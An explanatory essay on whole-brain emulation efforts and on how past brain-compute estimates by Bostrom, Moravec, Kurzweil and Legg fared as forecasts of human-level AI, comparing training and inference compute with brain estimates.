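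BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, added the missing half of the loop. Its body has 96 muscles and moves through simulated fluid in real time. The worm senses an attractive chemical and zigzags towards it, much as a living worm does. Removing the neurons' branches or the connections between cells impaired the worm's forward movement, so the simulated nervous system contributes to the behaviour.

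But BAAIWorm includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons and reproduces one kind of behaviour. Zhao and colleagues checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and assigned values to the others by grouping cells with similar functions. Nobody had measured the strengths of the synapses, so they chose strengths that reproduced recorded activity. BAAIWorm is a clear advance on the simulations Carlsmith knew of, but it does not yet reproduce the worm's behaviour across contexts.

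Other groups have built realistic fly bodies that walk and fly, usually controlled by an artificial neural network rather than the fly's own circuits. After the male fly's connectome became public, a developer connected a simulation of it to the video game *DOOM*. The program converted the brightness and colours on the screen into signals for the fly's visual neurons, and the activity of other neurons into commands to move, turn and shoot. IlSoftware.it points out that developers decided which neurons drove which commands. The game therefore shows that the network responds to input, but not that it controls a body as a fly's brain does.

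A simulated human brain would need input in the form that the senses give a biological brain, with signals reaching the right neurons in a code those neurons can use. The retina alone has about a million output fibres. The virtual surroundings could be imperfect, since people manage well enough in video games.

### Size against fidelity

CerebroSim has as many neurons as a human brain, but its individual connections are random because brain scans supplied only regional averages. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that data combining spikes with precise anatomy are still scarce and that the recording methods do not yet scale to a whole brain.

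Scans of two people would give broadly similar averages, even though the two have different memories and skills. Neuroscientists think much of this difference lies in which neurons connect and how strongly, and drawing connections at random from the averages discards that information. Similarly, a language model with randomly shuffled weights would have the same size and use the same number of FLOPs per word, but it would write gibberish.

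Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) gave an artificial network of about 45,000 units the real connections of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. Its units came to respond in ways biologists had already seen in the corresponding cells. This match depended strongly on having the right connections and on knowing which excite and which inhibit.

Even statistical wiring far more sophisticated than CerebroSim's can have this weakness. The latest model from the Blue Brain Project simulates 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex in detail, with 14.2 billion synapses. Its builders still connected neurons by proximity, but then removed connections until the density matched experiments. The model's activity resembles recordings from living animals in several respects, but this does not show that the individual connections are right. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such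 a network is realistically connected only "in the statistical sense".

The same issue came up when Markus Diesmann's group at Jülich announced plans to simulate a network of 20 billion neurons on the JUPITER supercomputer. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* quotes Thomas Nowotny, a mathematical physicist at the University of Sussex, as saying that even if researchers can run simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". Diesmann's case for the project is that large networks can do things that small ones cannot, which researchers can study without copying anyone's brain.

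### How much biological detail a mind needs

Some researchers think a mind could do without most of this detail. Their best example is the fly model, which predicts a good deal with crude neurons and a single fitted number. Another reason to think so is that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, yet both worms crawl, feed and avoid danger. Human brains also keep working when synapses fail to transmit spikes and when individual cells die. Bossard and colleagues argue more generally that a model's adequacy depends on what it has to explain, not on how much detail it contains.

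This argument is more persuasive for a mind in general than for a copy of a particular person. The differences between two worms may not affect whether they can find food, but Zanichelli and colleagues suggest they may contribute to differences in behaviour. In people, such differences could include everything that distinguishes one person's memories from another's.

Experiments on small animals could test how much detail a simulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individual and using them to build a very detailed model. Researchers could then remove one feature at a time, such as the neuropeptides or the branches of the dendrites, and see when the model stops behaving like the animal. The comparison should include the effects of silencing particular neurons, and situations that were not used to fit the model. If a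 simple model passed, low estimates of the computing power a brain needs would be more credible, though a result from a worm whose neurons rarely spike might not apply to people.

The zebrafish larva may provide an early test of how much knowing a brain's wiring improves predictions of its activity. Researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours during nine tasks, and they are now mapping the same fish's connectome.

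Sceptics reply that there is "still no convincing digital worm". An introduction to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 answers that no computational model of a worm existed when Blue Brain began in 2005, whereas researchers now have insect connectomes and several working prototypes. This exaggerates the contrast, because the report itself mentions a 1991 model of the worm's movement. Researchers have made progress since 2005, but mostly in gathering data. Schons expects the first human brain emulation within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar forecast.

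### Learning from brain activity instead

Another approach trains an AI model to predict brain activity without mapping the brain's wiring. Stanford University announced such a project on 2 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person. In the first of ten rounds, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, *Stanford Digital Brain Project*, 2026). The scanners will measure blood oxygen and magnetic fields, neither of which reveals the spikes of individual neurons.

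The Transmitter reports doubts about the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility. In its article *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), published nine days later, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debate the wider questions of whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps to explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. The term "digital twin" is also disputed. Zhang's review reserves it for a model of one living person that is updated with new measurements, so a general model trained on 100 people would not qualify.

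Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the limits of prediction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but it would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one that the diary never mentions. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

Predicting neural activity can also require a lot of data. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, based on how quickly the results improved with more data, that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

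### Consciousness

Zanichelli and colleagues do not address the separate question of whether a working simulation would be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that simulating a mind would not be enough to make a computer understand anything, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, reply that thinking is unlike rain and that the right pattern of processing would produce a mind on any hardware. Comparing the simulation's behaviour with a person's cannot settle the dispute, because both sides could accept that the two would match perfectly.

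## What did matching the brain's speed say about when human-level AI would come?

Most people who used the brain's speed to forecast human-level AI were estimating how much hardware a mind of any design would need. They did not expect programmers to copy a particular brain. They argued that once computers were that fast, software would be the only remaining obstacle to a system that could do most intellectual work about as well as a person.

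Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out the argument in two steps. First, as hardware improves, processing power greater than the brain's will become cheap within several decades. Second, researchers will probably then develop the software within about two decades. Human-level AI will therefore probably arrive before 2060. Estimates of the brain's computing power bear only on the first step, because the two decades in the second are a judgement about how hard the programming is.

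### The forecasts

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5×10^12 operations per second, and assumed that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months. Reaching Moravec's brain estimate of 10^14 would take about six doublings, and reaching Bostrom's own estimate of 10^17 would take about 16. He therefore expected supercomputers to reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer to use such machines.

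Bostrom made "a wild guess" that the software would take fifteen years, arriving in about 2012. He thought the brain might use only two or three learning rules, because the cortex seems to learn most of its specialised structure. In one experiment, researchers redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, and that region became sensitive to visual features. By 2008 he was more cautious, and put the chance of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

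Moravec expected supercomputers to be powerful enough for human-level AI about a decade after 1998, but he did not think anyone would use them for AI. He thought a machine costing tens of millions of dollars had better uses than imitating one person. He expected human-level AI to make economic sense only when a computer capable of 10^14 instructions per second cost about $1,000, which he forecast for the 2020s.

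Moravec also used the price of computing to explain why AI had progressed so slowly. He argued that AI programs ran at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990 because researchers moved to cheaper machines as computers improved. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read text and recognise speech.

Shane Legg wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* in December 2009 that computer power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI, 2028 as the mean of his distribution, and 2018 to 2036 as his 90 percent range. He thought neuroscientists were already close to understanding how the brain learns from rewards, and that machine-learning researchers would probably have models that could do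 the work of the cortex within ten years.

Carl Shulman questioned the narrow range in a comment on the post. He said that other people with similar expertise gave very different dates, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both AI and theoretical neuroscience roughly agreed with him, but acknowledged that they were probably a biased sample.

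### Could the software take arbitrarily long?

Having a fast computer does not put a limit on how long the software could take to write. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier criticised AI researchers for "fetishizing" Moore's law, the trend of rapid, regular growth in computing power. He pointed out that the problems processors have to solve grow too. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued in 2011 that the software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. He thought the scientific understanding was unlikely by 2045.

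In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Hanson (1998) questioned Moravec's evidence of progress, which came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by processing power. They worked instead on problems limited by how much a program knew, which faster computers might do little to solve.

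Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of knowledge. When Hanson pressed him, he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers. But he thought that in the conditions of 1998, computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

He illustrated this with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers each have a computer that performs 10^8 instructions per second, AI needs 10^14, and the price of computing halves every year. Their computers will be fast enough in year 20. If their employer fires 990 of them and spends the savings on supercomputers for the other ten, those machines will be fast enough in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson answered that the model needed an estimate of how many trials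 AI would take. Without one, if a larger workforce were no less efficient, the best plan would be to stop research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

Kurzweil agreed that the "hardware versus software challenge" was important, but believed that reverse engineering the brain would solve it. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he expected $1,000 of hardware to match the brain by 2020 and the software to follow around 2030. He argued that the brain's initial design must be fairly simple, because the human genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information without its repetitions. The brain's 100 trillion connections come from a process that starts partly at random and organises itself through experience.

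A short program can still be very hard to find. Kurzweil expected success by about 2030 because brain scanning and brain data were improving exponentially. AI Impacts objects that he never compared the pace of software development with that of hardware or measured it in years, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time. Developers built the AI systems of 2026 mainly by training large artificial networks on text and other data, not by reverse engineering the brain.

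### What follows if software is the last obstacle

According to *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), Shulman and Sandberg found that better hardware had improved AI in chess, computer vision and other areas, but that better software had often produced bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. They suggested that progress depended on rare ideas that had to come one after another. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten.

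Whether hardware or software is the obstacle also affects how much computing power will be left over when the first human-level AI is built. If hardware is the obstacle, the first such system will need about the largest computer its developers can afford, leaving little capacity for more copies. If software is the obstacle, computers will keep getting faster while researchers look for the right ideas. By the time the software is ready, there will be far more computing power than it needs, a surplus known as a hardware overhang.

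Suppose human-level AI needs 10^15 FLOP/s. Roadrunner's LINPACK speed in 2008 was enough to run one copy. If the software had first appeared in 2026, LineShine could have run about 2,200 copies. Sandberg therefore expected an early arrival to be gradual and a late one to be sudden. He considered a sudden arrival more dangerous, because society would have little time to prepare and developers would have strong incentives to neglect safety.

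Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, they could plausibly improve AI software faster and faster even if the amount of hardware stayed the same.

### Training and running

These forecasts compared the processing power of computers with the processing power needed to run a mind. But developers must train a modern AI system before they can run it, and training takes far more computation. In Carlsmith's example, training an image-recognition network took a billion times as many FLOPs as classifying one picture.

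Moravec foresaw part of this. He expected factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, to train the software that manufacturers would copy into every robot. But he treated this as a way for robots to "do more with less", and still based his date on the price of the robot's computer.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows how large the difference is. It has 175 billion adjustable values, or parameters, and its training text contained about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Producing one token takes about two FLOPs per parameter. Training takes about six per parameter for each token of text, because the program must also work out how to adjust every parameter:

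6 × 1.75×10^11 parameters × 3×10^11 tokens ≈ 3.15×10^23 FLOPs

Tianhe-1A, the fastest computer of 2010, would have needed nearly four years to train GPT-3 at its full LINPACK speed of 2.57×10^15 FLOP/s, which is far too slow to be practical. Running the trained model at ten tokens a second takes only 3.5×10^12 FLOP/s, so the same machine had enough arithmetic speed to run more than 700 copies at once.

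The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5×10^26 FLOPs. Tianhe-1A would have needed about 6,200 years to do the same computation. The table compares these training runs with the computation a brain would perform over 30 years if it did the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Task | FLOPs | Time at 10^15 FLOP/s | Time on Tianhe-1A | Time on LineShine |
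|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 | 3.15×10^23 | 10 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 days |
| Thirty years of a human brain | 9.5×10^23 | 30 years | 12 years | 5 days |
| Training Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 16,000 years | 6,200 years | 7.2 years |

The times assume LINPACK speed. AI companies train their models at lower precision on chips designed for it, which is much faster.

The middle row shows that progress would be slow on a computer as fast as a brain, even if its software learned as efficiently as a person does. Each attempt to raise an adult mind would take decades, and researchers would probably need many attempts.

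The computing power needed for training also weakens Sandberg's conclusion that there would be no spare hardware if human-level AI arrived early. A computer that could train GPT-3 in a month would need to sustain about 1.2×10^17 FLOP/s, enough to run about 35,000 copies of the model at ten tokens a second each. Developers with barely enough hardware to train a system can therefore run many copies of it as soon as training ends.

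### The forecasts in late 2026

AI systems now outperform nearly all people at some kinds of intellectual work. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code to 76,000. The newsletter Latent Space reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest version of the FrontierMath test, and that OpenAI claims artificial general intelligence has arrived. OpenAI says the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of completing tasks on a computer.

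Results on ordinary work are less impressive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were tested on tasks from the institute's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Whether human-level AI arrived on Legg's schedule therefore depends on how it is defined. Legg predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny its arrival when it happened.

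The hardware forecasts are easier to check:

| Forecast | Hardware | What happened | AI or its software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (1998) | Supercomputers reach 10^14 in 2004–2008 and 10^17 in 2015–2024 | Reached in 2005 and 2018 | Brain-inspired software by about 2012 |
| Moravec (1998) | 10^14 for about $1,000 in the 2020s | Nearly reached in 2022, for $1,600 | When the hardware is cheap |
| Kurzweil (about 2001) | Brain's capacity for $1,000 by 2020 | Not reached | Around 2030 |
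| Legg (2009) | Already sufficient | Enough to run GPT-3, too slow to train it | 2025 most likely |

The $1,600 machine is Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games with a peak 32-bit speed of about 8×10^13 FLOP/s. That is less than a hundredth of either figure Kurzweil gave for the brain. Moravec did not always expect AI to arrive as soon as the hardware was cheap. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* quotes a later article in which he forecast a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

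AI companies use much larger machines than any of these forecasts required. One H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough for the brain's tasks. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that a data centre at New Carlisle, which Amazon operates for Anthropic, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, or 7×10^20 FLOP/s at that precision. Epoch AI has since named SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the largest. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a worldwide total equal to 15 million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

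One running copy of a model needs only a small part of this. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but a model that uses 10^12 parameters for each token needs a fifth of 10^15 FLOP/s even at 100 tokens a second. In practice, such a model runs on several chips because one chip cannot hold all the parameters, and those chips serve many users at once.

Memory and data movement limit these systems, as they do brain simulations. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes an Epoch AI index of how many AI agents a chip can serve at once. By this index, one Nvidia GB300 can serve as many agents as eight of the company's older H200 chips, a much larger advantage than it has in 8-bit arithmetic speed. In a test with a real model, however, the GB300 achieved only about half the throughput the index predicted.

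Legg's remark that computer power was no longer the issue therefore looks right about running AI but wrong about training it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has been growing fivefold a year. Legg had allowed for some of this by noting that faster computers would help researchers find algorithms and let them use less efficient ones.

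There was a kind of hardware overhang, but much of it was manufacturing capacity. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games. They could quickly switch to making AI chips, and the world's supply of AI computing power has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

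### Were the brain estimates informative?

In the estimates' favour, capable AI appeared at about the time and on about the scale that Moravec expected. He said that progress would follow the computing power available to researchers, and that machines would match people in more and more skills as cheap computers approached 10^14 instructions per second. The estimates also compare reasonably well with the computing power needed to run AI models. Drexler regards large language models as further evidence that the brain's capacity is no more than 10^15 FLOP/s, and their success makes it harder to argue that intelligent behaviour needs anything like 10^21 FLOP/s.

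However, the forecasters reached similar dates from conflicting assumptions. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed was 100 to 200 times Moravec's, and he added ten years for software. Legg thought the hardware was already sufficient but still expected human-level AI to take about fifteen more years. Kurzweil's forecast for cheap hardware was far off, but his date of about 2030 for the software still looks reasonable. If that date proves correct, it will be mostly for reasons other than his estimate of the brain's speed.

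Computing power also explains only part of AI's progress. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4's initial training used more data than any earlier model's, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted what abilities a model would have at a given level of skill at predicting text.

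The amount of computation a task requires is not fixed, either. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. An estimate based on the brain can suggest how much computation is enough, but better software may soon need far less.

The estimates might have been more useful for predicting when human-level AI would come if forecasters had applied them to training. A brain running for thirty years within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would perform about 10^22 to 10^26 FLOPs. If the computation used in training runs grows fivefold a year, it crosses that range in less than six years, so even a very uncertain brain estimate would have given a fairly narrow range of dates once such growth began. But this assumes that software learns as efficiently as a person, who also starts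 with a brain shaped by evolution. Grok 4's training used about five times the top of the range, and more recent models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.
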